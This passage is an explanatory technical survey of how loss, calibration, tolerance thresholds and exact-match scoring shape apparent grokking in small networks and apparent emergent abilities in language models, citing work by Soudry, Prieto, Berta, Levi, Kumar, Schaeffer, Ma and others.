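The proof covers deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer after the ReLU units have stopped switching on and off. In a small experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam did not converge to the maximum-margin direction. They also trained a convolutional network, a standard type for images, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and tracked it on a validation set of held-out examples.

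| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The weights kept growing, as the theory for linear models predicts. Soudry and colleagues argue that the weights' slow change in direction helps explain why training past zero training error can still improve generalization. This run only weakly supports that. Validation error fell by 3.3 percentage points by epoch 400, when the network still got a few training examples wrong, and by 0.2 points over the next 3,600 epochs. From epoch 2,000 to 4,000, with training error at 0% throughout, it fell by 0.02 points.

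### When softmax rounds to exactly 1

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a softmax probability can be rounded to exactly 1. Standard code first subtracts the highest logit from all the logits. When the correct class has the highest logit, the softmax denominator is then 1 plus the exponentials of the wrong classes. In float32, a common 32-bit number format, adding less than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 leaves it at 1. If the wrong classes' exponentials add up to less than that, the computed probability is 1, and both the loss and the gradient on the correct logit are exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

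Barron and colleagues calculate the margin above which the computed loss rounds to zero. The margin is the correct logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the wrong logits. That logarithm is a smooth approximation of the highest wrong logit. The limit is 16.6 in float32, 36.7 in float64, and only 5.5 in the 16-bit format bfloat16. In bfloat16, the loss on an example rounds to zero once the true probability of the correct class passes about 0.996. With logits of (9, −9, −9) and the first class correct, the true loss is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, but standard float32 code returns zero.

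Prieto and colleagues argue that this rounding is why grokking often fails without weight decay. They trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. When they trained on 40% of the pairs, test accuracy stayed at chance. With more training data, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when softmax collapse set in. The collapse came later in float64 than in float32. Setting the gradient of the correct class to zero by hand stopped the improvement in much the same way, so losing that gradient is enough to cause the failure.

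Their first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. For a logit x, the function is x + 1 if x is zero or more and 1/(1 − x) if x is negative. For logits of (20, 0, 0), StableMax gives the correct class a probability of 21/23, or 0.91, while softmax in float32 gives exactly 1. With StableMax, the network that had stayed at chance with 40% of the pairs grokked without weight decay. Its weights grew substantially as it grokked, which is evidence against the view that grokking requires the weights to shrink.

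The other remedy, ⊥Grad, targets the growth of the logits itself. Before each update, it removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights. A small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations, without first overfitting. Removing the growth also removed the delay, which is stronger evidence that the growth causes the delay than the alignment of the updates alone. Weight decay pulls the weights back along the same direction, and Prieto and colleagues think this is why it induces grokking so reliably.

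Squared error on raw outputs penalizes overshooting the target, so it doesn't reward making the outputs ever larger. This may explain why Kumar and colleagues' modular-addition run could grok without weight decay. It cannot be a complete explanation, since Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in such settings.

Barron and colleagues fix the rounding error without replacing softmax. If m is the margin as they measure it, the gradient on the correct logit is 1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1. The equivalent form −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)) avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers and stays accurate up to a margin of about 88. They compared this version with standard cross-entropy and StableMax on addition modulo 31, using Adam and weight decay. In float32, mean test accuracy was 94.3% with standard cross-entropy, 97.3% with StableMax and 100% with the repaired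 version. The first two varied by about 5 points between runs, so it is unclear which of them is better. StableMax was also designed for training without weight decay, so this comparison tests it outside its intended setting.

The benefit of the repair was clearer in a run without weight decay, on a² + b² modulo 97. Training went the same way with standard cross-entropy and the repaired version until test accuracy reached 61%, when the margin hit the float32 limit. Accuracy then rose to 85% with the repaired version but fell to 23% with the standard one, because the rounded gradients led Adam to take a very large step.

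With weight decay, the margin eventually stops growing. Barron and colleagues predict that under Adam it levels off near ln(1/ε), where the shrinking gradient step balances the weight decay. For the default ε of 10⁻⁸ this is 18.4, and they measured 17.9. The cross-entropy at such a margin is roughly ε, so the loss on these tasks ends at around 10⁻⁸. Barron and colleagues note that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. This kind of rounding is therefore mainly a concern for small tasks that a network can fit perfectly.

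### Test loss that rises while accuracy holds

Scaling up the logits always lowers the loss when every answer is right, but it also makes any wrong answers more confident. Suppose nine in ten test examples have logits of (2, 0, 0) and one in ten has (0, 2, 0), with the correct class listed first. The table shows the effect of multiplying all the logits by the same number.

| Scale | Loss on a right answer | Loss on a wrong answer | Mean cross-entropy | Accuracy |
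|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 2.24 | 0.44 | 90% |
| 1.45 | 0.105 | 3.00 | 0.39 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.036 | 4.04 | 0.44 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.001 | 8.00 | 0.80 | 90% |

As the scale increases, the loss on a right answer soon gets close to zero, while the loss on a wrong answer grows almost in proportion to the scale. The mean loss is lowest at a scale of about 1.45, where the network gives its top class a probability of 0.90, equal to its accuracy. At a scale of 4, it gives its top class a probability of more than 0.999 on every example and is still wrong on one in ten.

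The mean loss can rise even as the network corrects some of its mistakes. If the network had corrected three in ten of its mistakes between scale 1 and scale 4, its accuracy would have risen from 90% to 93%, but its mean loss would also have risen, from 0.44 to 0.56.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) described this pattern in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They trained a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100 and cut the learning rate, the size of the training steps, tenfold at epoch 250. Test error and test loss both dropped immediately. The loss then rose for the rest of training, while the error fell from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted the loss without overfitting the error rate, which made its predictions more accurate but its probabilities less realistic.

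Soudry and colleagues had a mathematical reason to expect this. If the maximum-margin classifier gets at least one validation example wrong, the validation loss must eventually grow in proportion to the logarithm of training time, even if the error rate improves. In their CIFAR-10 run, the validation loss more than doubled while the error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. If the wrong answers account for nearly all of the final loss of 1.18, their average loss is about 13, which corresponds to a probability of roughly two in a million for the correct class.

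Mukhoti and colleagues checked which examples cause the rise by plotting the test loss separately for right and wrong answers. They trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. After epoch 150, when the learning rate dropped, the average test loss rose markedly. The whole increase came from misclassified examples, while the loss on correctly classified ones kept falling. The predicted probabilities became more concentrated on a single class for both right and wrong answers, as in the table when the scale increases.

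Focal loss reduces a network's incentive to become more confident by multiplying the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class and γ is a constant. With γ = 2 and p = 0.9, an example's loss is 1% of its usual value. Networks trained with focal loss showed a much smaller rise in test cross-entropy on misclassified examples. Their last-layer weights were at first larger than those of the network trained with cross-entropy, but the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250. This supports larger weights as a cause of the rising loss, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of logit size because focal loss also changes which examples most influence training.

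### Splitting the loss into calibration and refinement

A rising test loss can mean that the network has become overconfident, or that it has become worse at telling the classes apart. Berta and colleagues separate the two by writing the expected loss as a sum:

loss = calibration error + refinement error

Refinement error and calibration error are defined by replacing each output of the network with the true class frequencies among the inputs that receive that output. The refinement error is the loss that remains after this replacement, and the calibration error is the amount by which the replacement lowers the loss. Berta and colleagues prove that no other relabelling of the outputs would give a lower loss. A network with a high refinement error gives similar outputs to inputs of different classes, and no adjustment of its probabilities can fix that.

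The true frequencies are unknown, so the split has to be estimated. Berta and colleagues do this with temperature scaling, a method that Guo and colleagues popularized. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, which leaves accuracy unchanged. The temperature is chosen to minimize the loss on a validation set. Berta and colleagues use the loss after scaling to estimate the refinement error, and the reduction in loss to estimate the calibration error.

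In the three-class example, temperature scaling sets the scale of the logits to 1.45, whatever it was before. If the classes are equally common and the mistakes are spread evenly among them, no other remapping of the predicted probabilities gives a lower loss, so the refinement error is 0.39 in every row. The rise in the loss therefore comes entirely from the calibration error, which is about 0.05 at scale 1, 0.04 at scale 2 and 0.41 at scale 4.

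Berta and colleagues tracked both parts of the loss, calibration error and refinement error, while training an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10. Calibration error reached its minimum first and refinement error later. The total loss was lowest at an epoch in between, when neither part was at its minimum. They left out weight decay to make the effect more visible, so an ordinary run would show it less strongly.

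This matters for early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that scores best on the validation set. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is a compromise between the two errors, even though temperature scaling can remove most of the calibration error after training. Berta and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss after temperature scaling. They tested this with ordinary weight decay and ten runs per dataset, and applied temperature scaling to every chosen checkpoint. The table gives the average test cross-entropy for the 18-layer network, where SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

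| Measure used to choose the checkpoint | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.161 | 1.015 | 0.120 |
| Squared error on probabilities | 0.154 | 1.014 | 0.118 |
| Accuracy | 0.155 | 1.001 | 0.124 |
| Cross-entropy after temperature scaling | 0.154 | 0.983 | 0.119 |

Compared with stopping on plain cross-entropy, the new rule lowered the test loss by about 4% on CIFAR-10, 3% on CIFAR-100 and 1% on SVHN. With a larger network, the reductions were about 2%, 3% and zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 94.6% to 95.1% with the smaller network, but on CIFAR-100 it hardly changed. The benefits are modest, but the rule requires no extra training, only fitting one number after each epoch.

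Soudry and colleagues instead recommend stopping on the validation error rate and disregarding the validation loss, because growth of the logits doesn't affect the error rate. The temperature-scaled loss is also unaffected by this growth, and it reflects changes that don't push any example across the threshold. On a benchmark of tabular datasets (rows of numbers and categories), Berta and colleagues found that stopping on accuracy often led to a poor test loss, even after temperature scaling. Stopping on the temperature-scaled loss often gave better accuracy than stopping on the plain loss, but the advantage was clear only for datasets of about 10,000 examples or more, with around 1,600 of them for validation. Results on smaller datasets were too noisy to favour either rule.

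The calibration error doesn't always reach its minimum first. In a theoretical analysis of regularized linear classifiers, Berta and colleagues varied the strength of a penalty on large weights, where a stronger penalty has an effect similar to stopping earlier. If most features were about equally informative, calibration was best under a stronger penalty. If only a few features were informative, refinement could reach its best value first, and a rule of training past the lowest validation loss would then worsen refinement. Choosing the penalty strength by refinement reduced the loss in both situations, by up to 25% where the two minima were far apart.

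### When accuracy is right to ignore a change in loss

If the logits all grow by the same factor and the user needs only the top answer, the change in loss has no practical effect, so it doesn't matter that accuracy fails to reflect it. The same is true if the user plans to apply temperature scaling before using the probabilities, because the scaling reverses the growth.

Accuracy is an incomplete measure when decisions depend on the predicted probabilities. Guo and colleagues give the example of a medical system that passes a case to a doctor when the network's confidence in its diagnosis is low. Suppose the network in the three-class example refers every case with a top probability below 0.95. Its accuracy is 90% at both scale 1 and scale 4. At scale 1, the top probability is always 0.79, so a doctor sees every case. At scale 4, it is always above 0.999, so a doctor sees none of them, not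 even the one in ten that the network gets wrong.

A change in refinement can also lower the loss while accuracy stays the same. Suppose that further training changes the logits on the wrong answers from (0, 2, 0) to (0, 0.5, 0) and leaves those on the right answers at (2, 0, 0). Accuracy is still 90%, but the mean cross-entropy falls from 0.44 to 0.35. Rescaling the original logits could reduce it only to 0.39. The network is now less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, so a user could identify the mistakes by setting a confidence threshold.

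Comparing the loss before and after temperature scaling is therefore a practical way to decide whether a change at constant accuracy matters. If only the unscaled loss has changed, the model's confidence has probably shifted in a way that a single temperature can correct. The comparison needs held-out data on which the model makes some mistakes. On a training set with 100% accuracy, larger logits always lower the loss, so the best temperature and the scaled loss both go to zero, whatever the network has learned. Mukhoti and colleagues also note that temperature scaling does not keep a model calibrated when the data differ from those used to fit the temperature.

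## Accuracy made from regression error by choosing a threshold

A regression network outputs numbers that should match targets. It doesn't score classes, so argmax can't determine which outputs are correct. Researchers can instead compute an accuracy by choosing a tolerance and counting an output as correct if its error is smaller. Some demonstrations of grokking use this kind of accuracy, and the tolerance can determine whether a run appears to grok.

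### A student network that copies a teacher

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trained a student network to copy the outputs of a teacher network. The teacher has fixed random weights, and the student has the same architecture but different starting weights. Both networks have five inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units each and five outputs. Liu and colleagues generated 100 training inputs and 100 test inputs at random, used the teacher's outputs as targets, and trained the student for 100,000 steps. To imitate classification, they set a tolerance of 0.01 by hand.

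When the student's starting weights were half the usual size, it generalized quickly at every level of weight decay. When they were twice the usual size, the student never generalized without weight decay, grokked with a small amount (0.03), and generalized sooner with a large amount (1). The number of steps to 95% training accuracy was the same at every setting from 0.03 to 1, while the number of steps to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the weight decay.

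Liu and colleagues attribute the delay to the size of the weights. A student with large weights can fit the training examples in many ways that fail on new inputs. Once the training loss is close to zero, only weight decay still changes the weights, and their size shrinks as e^(−γt), where γ is the weight decay and t is time. If the student generalizes when the size has fallen from w₀ to w₁, the delay is ln(w₀/w₁)/γ. This explains why the delay is inversely proportional to the weight decay, but not why test accuracy should jump, since the weights shrink gradually.

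### Why the test loss lags in a linear model

In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024) simplified the construction enough to solve it analytically. In their basic model, the student and teacher are weight vectors S and T, and each outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. If D = S − T, the student's error on an input x is D·x. Each input has d independent components drawn from a standard normal distribution, and there are N training examples. The ratio λ = d/N largely determines how the model behaves.

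The test loss is the mean squared error over all possible inputs. For these inputs it equals the squared length of D, so an error in any direction counts equally. The training loss is the mean over the N training inputs, which by chance vary more in some directions than in others. Let ν be the variance of the training inputs along one of their natural axes (the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix). Gradient descent with a small learning rate η shrinks the squared error along that axis as e^(−4ηνt), where t is now the number of steps. If D starts with length 1 and is spread evenly over the axes, then

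test loss = average of e^(−4ηνt)

training loss = average of ν e^(−4ηνt)

An axis with a small ν contributes to the lag because the student learns slowly along it, and because the remaining error has little effect on the training loss but counts in full in the test loss.

When d and N are large, the non-zero values of ν lie between (1 − √λ)² and (1 + √λ)², by a standard result on random matrices. If λ is below 1, only the slowest axes matter late in training. Both losses then fall at nearly the same exponential rate, and the test loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √λ)², which is about 380 for λ = 0.9. If λ is above 1, there are fewer examples than input components, so the training inputs don't vary along some axes. The student can't learn anything along those axes, and without weight decay the test loss levels off at 1 − 1/λ.

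### How a steady fall in loss becomes a jump in accuracy

Levi and colleagues count an output as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance ε. The errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance equal to the loss L, so

accuracy = erf(√(ε/(2L)))

Here erf is the error function. The formula gives the probability that a normal variable lies within √(ε/L) standard deviations of its mean. It gives training accuracy when L is the training loss and test accuracy when L is the test loss.

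| Loss L | Tolerance in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100ε | 0.1 | 8.0% |
| 25ε | 0.2 | 15.9% |
| 4ε | 0.5 | 38.3% |
| ε | 1 | 68.3% |
| ε/4 | 2 | 95.4% |
| ε/9 | 3 | 99.7% |

As the loss falls 400-fold, from 100ε to ε/4, accuracy rises from 8% to 95%. The student trains on the squared error without using the tolerance, so nothing special happens to the loss during this rise. However, the effect of the loss on accuracy varies. A 10% fall in the loss adds about 0.4 percentage points to accuracy at a loss of 100ε, and about 2.5 points at a loss of ε.

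Accuracy also rises during the apparent plateau before the jump. While the loss is far above ε, accuracy is approximately 0.8√(ε/L), so if the loss halves every 1,000 steps, accuracy doubles every 2,000 steps. A rise from 0.5% to 1% to 2% is hard to see on an axis from 0 to 100%, even though the loss has fallen to a sixteenth of what it was.

Levi and colleagues define the grokking time as the number of steps between 95% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy, which is the time between the two losses reaching ε/4. Late in training, this is the time the test loss needs to fall by the factor that separates it from the training loss. Dividing the logarithm of that factor by the rate of decay, 4η(1 − √λ)², gives

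grokking time ≈ −ln(1 − √λ) / (2η(1 − √λ)²)

The table applies the formula with a learning rate of 0.01.

| Input components per example (λ) | Late test loss ÷ training loss | Grokking time in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 716 |
| 0.9 | 380 | 56,000 |

The grokking time grows without limit as λ approaches 1. The formula holds for very small tolerances and overstates the delay for larger ones. At λ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, which Levi and colleagues used in their experiments, the model's loss equations give a delay of about 20,000 steps.

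The tolerance doesn't appear in the formula. Making an already small tolerance smaller delays the rises in training and test accuracy by almost the same number of steps, so the tolerance doesn't create the lag, which is present in the losses. It hides the steady improvement in test loss until the loss gets close to ε. Levi and colleagues call grokking in this model an artefact of how accuracy is defined and reject the view that it marks a change from memorization to understanding. This is a fair description of the jump in accuracy, but at λ = 0.9 the student does perform much worse on new inputs than on training inputs for a long time.

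In this model, multiplying the student's starting weights by α multiplies both losses by (1 + α²)/2, which has the same effect on accuracy as dividing the tolerance by that number. Doubling the starting weights is therefore equivalent to making the tolerance 2.5 times stricter. In the nonlinear networks of Liu and colleagues, larger starting weights can also change which solution the student finds, so this equivalence may not hold.

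### More outputs make the jump steeper

Levi and colleagues also analysed students with several outputs, where an answer is correct if its squared error, averaged over the outputs, is below the tolerance ε. Errors differ greatly between examples when there is only one output, so the examples cross the tolerance at very different times. Averaging over many outputs makes the errors more alike, so most examples cross at about the same time.

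Under their formula, the loss has to fall nearly 1,000-fold for accuracy to rise from 5% to 95% when there is one output. With 50 outputs it has to fall by about half, and with 700 by only 16%. The same smooth loss curve could therefore produce a gradual rise in accuracy or a nearly vertical step, depending on how many numbers make up an answer.

As the number of outputs grows, the grokking time first increases and then decreases. It increases at first because the loss averages over the outputs, so each weight gets a smaller gradient and learning slows down. Levi and colleagues attribute the later decrease to accuracy approaching 100% for any loss and any tolerance as outputs are added. Their formula implies this only when the loss is below the tolerance, since accuracy approaches zero when the loss is above it. The grokking time decreases in their experiments because they scale the starting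 weights so that the initial loss is 1 divided by the number of outputs. With a tolerance of 0.001 and 1,000 outputs, the initial loss already equals the tolerance, so hardly any delay is possible.

### One run plotted at several tolerances

Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of the tolerance by plotting accuracy at several tolerances for a single run of the student-teacher task from *Omnigrok*. Some of the plots showed grokking and others did not, although they all came from the same network with the same losses. The training and test losses followed each other throughout. Kumar and colleagues call the grokking in this run a mirage that comes from trying different tolerances and choosing one that gives a striking plot.

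The linear model's accuracy formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a student with one output has a root-mean-square error of 0.05 on training examples and 0.2 on test examples after 1,000 steps, and these errors fall to 0.01 and 0.05 after 100,000 steps. The table gives the accuracies for three error tolerances.

| Tolerance | Training, step 1,000 | Test, step 1,000 | Training, step 100,000 | Test, step 100,000 |
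|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 38% | 100% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 16% | 4% | 68% | 16% |

With a tolerance of 0.5, the student seems to generalize almost immediately. With 0.1, it seems to fit the training examples early and generalize much later. With 0.01, it seems not to have finished learning even the training examples. Only the tolerance of 0.1, which lies between the typical training and test errors at step 1,000, produces a plot that looks like grokking.

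Kumar and colleagues are not entirely consistent about what the task shows. In another appendix, they count what appears to be the same task as a case of grokking because generalization is delayed, even though its loss curves look different. The tolerance sweep is strong evidence that an accuracy plot alone can't establish grokking in a regression task, but weaker evidence that generalization wasn't delayed, because test loss can lag moderately behind training loss without looking unusual.

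Researchers also choose a second kind of threshold, the accuracy a run must reach to count as having grokked. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of networks with about 12,000 parameters, recalculated its results with this cut-off at 60%, 70% and 80%. At four levels of weight decay, the share of runs that grokked was 20%, 27%, 90% and 0% with the 70% cut-off, and 20%, 17%, 70% and 0% with the 80% cut-off. The third level had the highest share in both cases. The cut-off had a larger effect on another result, in which between 8 and 23 of 100 runs changed outcome when the same training was moved between two types of processor.

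### Measuring how sharp a jump is

If the metric causes the jump, the steepness of the jump should depend on both the metric and how fast the loss is falling. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (Miller, Gleeson and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to measure this steepness by fitting the same S-shaped curve, based on the error function, to training accuracy and to test accuracy. Each fit gives the time at which accuracy is halfway up its rise and the steepness at that point. The paper compares the steepness with the relative grokking gap, which is the delay between the two midpoints divided by the time of the training midpoint.

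They applied the method to the linear model and to a two-layer network that learns whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. For the network, they lengthened the delay by adding random, irrelevant bits to the input. In both settings, test accuracy rose more gradually when the relative delay was longer, both in absolute terms and compared with training accuracy.

For the linear model, Miller and colleagues explain the absolute trend with the chain rule. The slope of accuracy over time is the slope of the loss over time multiplied by the sensitivity of accuracy to the loss. The sensitivity is the same whenever the loss crosses a given level, but an exponentially falling loss that reaches that level later is falling more slowly when it does. However, for the values of λ given in the paper, 1.003 to 1.1, the test loss never gets near the tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰. At λ = 1.003,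 for example, it levels off at about 0.003. The absolute trend does follow from the equations of Levi and colleagues when λ is below 1, because the decay rate 4η(1 − √λ)² shrinks as λ approaches 1.

A late jump can take many training steps and still look abrupt, because grokking plots usually have a logarithmic time axis. On such an axis, a rise from step 10,000 to step 20,000 is as wide as one from step 100 to step 200.

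Miller and colleagues suggest that if accuracy rose in an S-shape in all cases of grokking, this might point to a thresholding mechanism like the one in the linear model. The S-shape would be weak evidence, because accuracy can also rise this way when the underlying score itself improves in an S-shape.

### How far the argument reaches

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, apply the point to grokking in general. They write that its striking appearance can often be attributed to the choice of metric, and that plots of the loss are less remarkable. They also argue that grokking is mostly limited to small algorithmic datasets, and that researchers have produced it on other data mainly by greatly enlarging the initial weights. They think its wider lesson is that researchers should look for better measures of progress when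 performance jumps surprisingly.

Jeffares and van der Schaar cite Kumar and colleagues for their claim about metrics, so it isn't independent evidence. The claim is also broader than its source, because Kumar and colleagues swept the tolerance on one regression task and contrast that task with their modular-addition run, where they found grokking in both loss and accuracy.

Levi and colleagues' argument depends on being able to calculate accuracy directly from the loss L and the threshold ε. They describe this as a peculiarity of their model that does not hold in more general settings. In their model, the errors always follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so the loss determines the whole distribution. The same approach worked well for a wide two-layer network with a nonlinear activation, but that network's task was also to match a teacher network's output within a tolerance.

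In classification by argmax, accuracy is not a function of cross-entropy, since two networks with the same cross-entropy can have very different accuracies. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2024), a later paper by the same three researchers, shows what this means for grokking in a linear classifier for two classes that differ along one useful direction, while all the other directions contain only noise. Test accuracy depends only on the ratio of the weight on the useful direction to the overall size of the weights on the noise, while cross-entropy depends on each quantity separately.

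This classifier groks when the number of noise directions is slightly less than half the number of training examples. It can then almost separate the training examples using the noise alone. It first develops large weights on the noise, which lower the training loss but raise the test loss. The weight on the useful direction keeps growing after the noise weights level off and eventually dominates, so the test loss falls and test accuracy approaches 100%. With plain gradient descent, test accuracy rose from the start, but with Adam it initially stayed at the chance level of 50%. Beck and colleagues did not choose a tolerance, and the delay corresponds to a real change in which features the classifier relies on.

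Delayed generalization can also appear in a regression model's loss. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove this in *To Grok Grokking* for linear regression with weight decay and more weights than training examples. The training loss affects only the part of the weights that changes the outputs on the training examples. The other part starts at random values and causes errors on new inputs until weight decay slowly shrinks it. The test loss can therefore stay high long after the training loss is close to zero, and the delay is inversely proportional to the weight decay, as in *Omnigrok*.

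Xu and colleagues also plotted one of their runs as both the loss and the share of outputs with a squared error of at most 0.01. The familiar plateau appeared in the thresholded plot. In this setting, then, the delay comes from the training, and the threshold explains why accuracy stays flat before it rises.

*Omnigrok* also reports cases that don't depend on a hand-picked tolerance. Liu and colleagues found delayed generalization on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with ten natural classes, when they used large starting weights and only 1,000 training images. In a task that involved predicting a property of molecules, the test loss itself dropped sharply after about 10,000 steps.

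It is still uncertain whether the linear model helps explain grokking in modular addition. In a preliminary comparison, Levi and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 50% to 90% of the possible pairs. The grokking time increased steeply as the training set got smaller, roughly as the inverse square of the distance from a critical value of λ, which resembles the linear formula near λ = 1. But they fitted the critical value to the data, and other explanations of grokking also predict long delays near the minimum amount of data needed to generalize. They state that their mechanism is not a general theory of grokking, because in some networks that grok, the test loss rises before it falls or the weights develop a special structure, and neither happens in their model. Zhao describes such structure in modular addition, where a network may gradually build wave-like representations of the numbers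 while its test accuracy barely changes. In that case a threshold may make the improvement look sudden, but the network has still learned a different way of computing the answer.

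## All-or-nothing scoring and sudden abilities in language models

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with even one wrong token. Much of the debate over whether large language models gain abilities suddenly is about how this score changes as per-token accuracy improves.

### Exact match as a power of token accuracy

Suppose an answer has n tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and mistakes on different tokens are independent. The probability of getting the first two tokens right is then p × p, and the probability of getting all n right is

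exact match = p^n

The table applies this to ten-token answers. The calculations assume that the model gives each correct token a probability of p, so the loss per token is −ln p, and that the model samples its answer from its own probabilities.

| Token accuracy p | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
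| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

For a ten-token answer, raising token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five mistakes in an average answer and about two thirds of the loss, but exact match gains only 11 points. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one mistake per average answer and adds 56 points. If exact match is p^n, where p is token accuracy and n is the number of tokens, its slope is n·p^(n−1). One more percentage point of token accuracy therefore adds about 0.02 points to exact match at p = 0.5 and about 9 points at p = 0.99.

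*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses this formula to explain how steady improvement can look sudden. In its illustration, the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters. Since p = e^(−loss), exact match equals e^(−n × loss), which stays near zero for small models and then climbs.

Under these assumptions, exact match depends only on the product of answer length and loss, n × loss, so a ten-token answer at a loss of 0.1 scores the same as a one-token answer at a loss of 1. If the loss follows a power law in model size, a longer answer shifts the exact-match curve towards larger models on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. For any length, exact match rises from 5% to 95% as the loss falls 58-fold. If the loss halved with each tenfold increase in model size, that rise would take a nearly million-fold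 increase in size. So if exact match appears to make this rise within one or two orders of magnitude, the loss on that task must fall faster, or the plot must miss part of the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a plot can miss part of the curve when the test set is too small to register the low accuracy of small models, or when there are too few large models to trace the rise.

For a single question, the independence assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because the probability that a model samples the reference answer is exactly the product of its token probabilities, each calculated after the correct preceding tokens. The formula can be inaccurate when p, the token accuracy, is an average over questions. Suppose answers are ten tokens long and token accuracy is 0.99 on half the questions and 0.61 on the rest. The average is 0.8, for which the formula predicts 11% exact match,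 but the actual rate is 46%, almost all of it from the easy half.

Without independence, exact match cannot be reliably predicted from average token accuracy. With ten tokens and an average of 0.9, exact match is 0% if every answer contains exactly one mistake, and 90% if a tenth of the answers have every token wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but defend it as a rough guide that reproduces the published curves. In their appendix, they also acknowledge that one step of the derivation is a non-rigorous approximation.

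### Independence tested on a parity task

Ma (2026), in *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, compared the formula with measurements taken throughout training. The task is to read 11 bits and report, after each bit, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. An initial output that is always 0 brings the total to 12 outputs. Bit accuracy is the share of correct outputs, and block accuracy, a form of exact match, is the share of inputs for which all 12 outputs are correct.

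Ma trained 310 small transformers on training sets of 21 sizes and measured block accuracy and bit accuracy on held-out inputs after each of 120 epochs. Across the 37,200 checkpoints, block accuracy had a correlation of 0.989 with bit accuracy raised to the twelfth power. The correlation was still 0.983 after Ma subtracted the average for each training-set size and epoch, so it isn't due only to both accuracies rising during training.

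Measured block accuracy was higher than predicted by 3.3 percentage points on average. The mean absolute gap was 3.5 points, so the deviations were mostly upward. Ma concludes that correct outputs tend to occur together, so the errors are not independent. Differences in difficulty between positions can't explain the gap, because the product of 12 unequal accuracies is always lower than the twelfth power of their mean. The average probably understates the gap in the middle of the rise, because the gap must be small when both accuracies are near 0% or 100%.

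In a separate experiment, Ma tracked 16 transformers for 600 epochs and aligned the runs at the epoch when each first reached 80% block accuracy. Twenty epochs earlier, bit accuracy averaged 88.6% and block accuracy 39.4%. If all 12 bits in a block were equally accurate and their errors independent, block accuracy would have been only 23% (0.886 to the twelfth power). Some of that difference comes from averaging over runs at different stages, but the product of the 12 separate bit accuracies was also lower than the measured block accuracy near the 80% threshold.

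These results support p^n as a somewhat pessimistic approximation, but they don't show that the scoring rule caused the whole jump. All-or-nothing scoring made a fairly abrupt change look more abrupt. In a run that Ma plotted in detail, bit accuracy also rose in jumps, though smaller ones. Under the same block score, a convolutional network trained on a larger set of examples improved gradually, while the transformer in the comparison improved abruptly.

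### Abilities that small models seem to lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which a score stays near chance as models grow and then rises well above it. They call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do, and they conclude that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this matters for AI safety because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

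On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the 13-billion-parameter version scored clearly higher. Google's LaMDA models improved in the same way at 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

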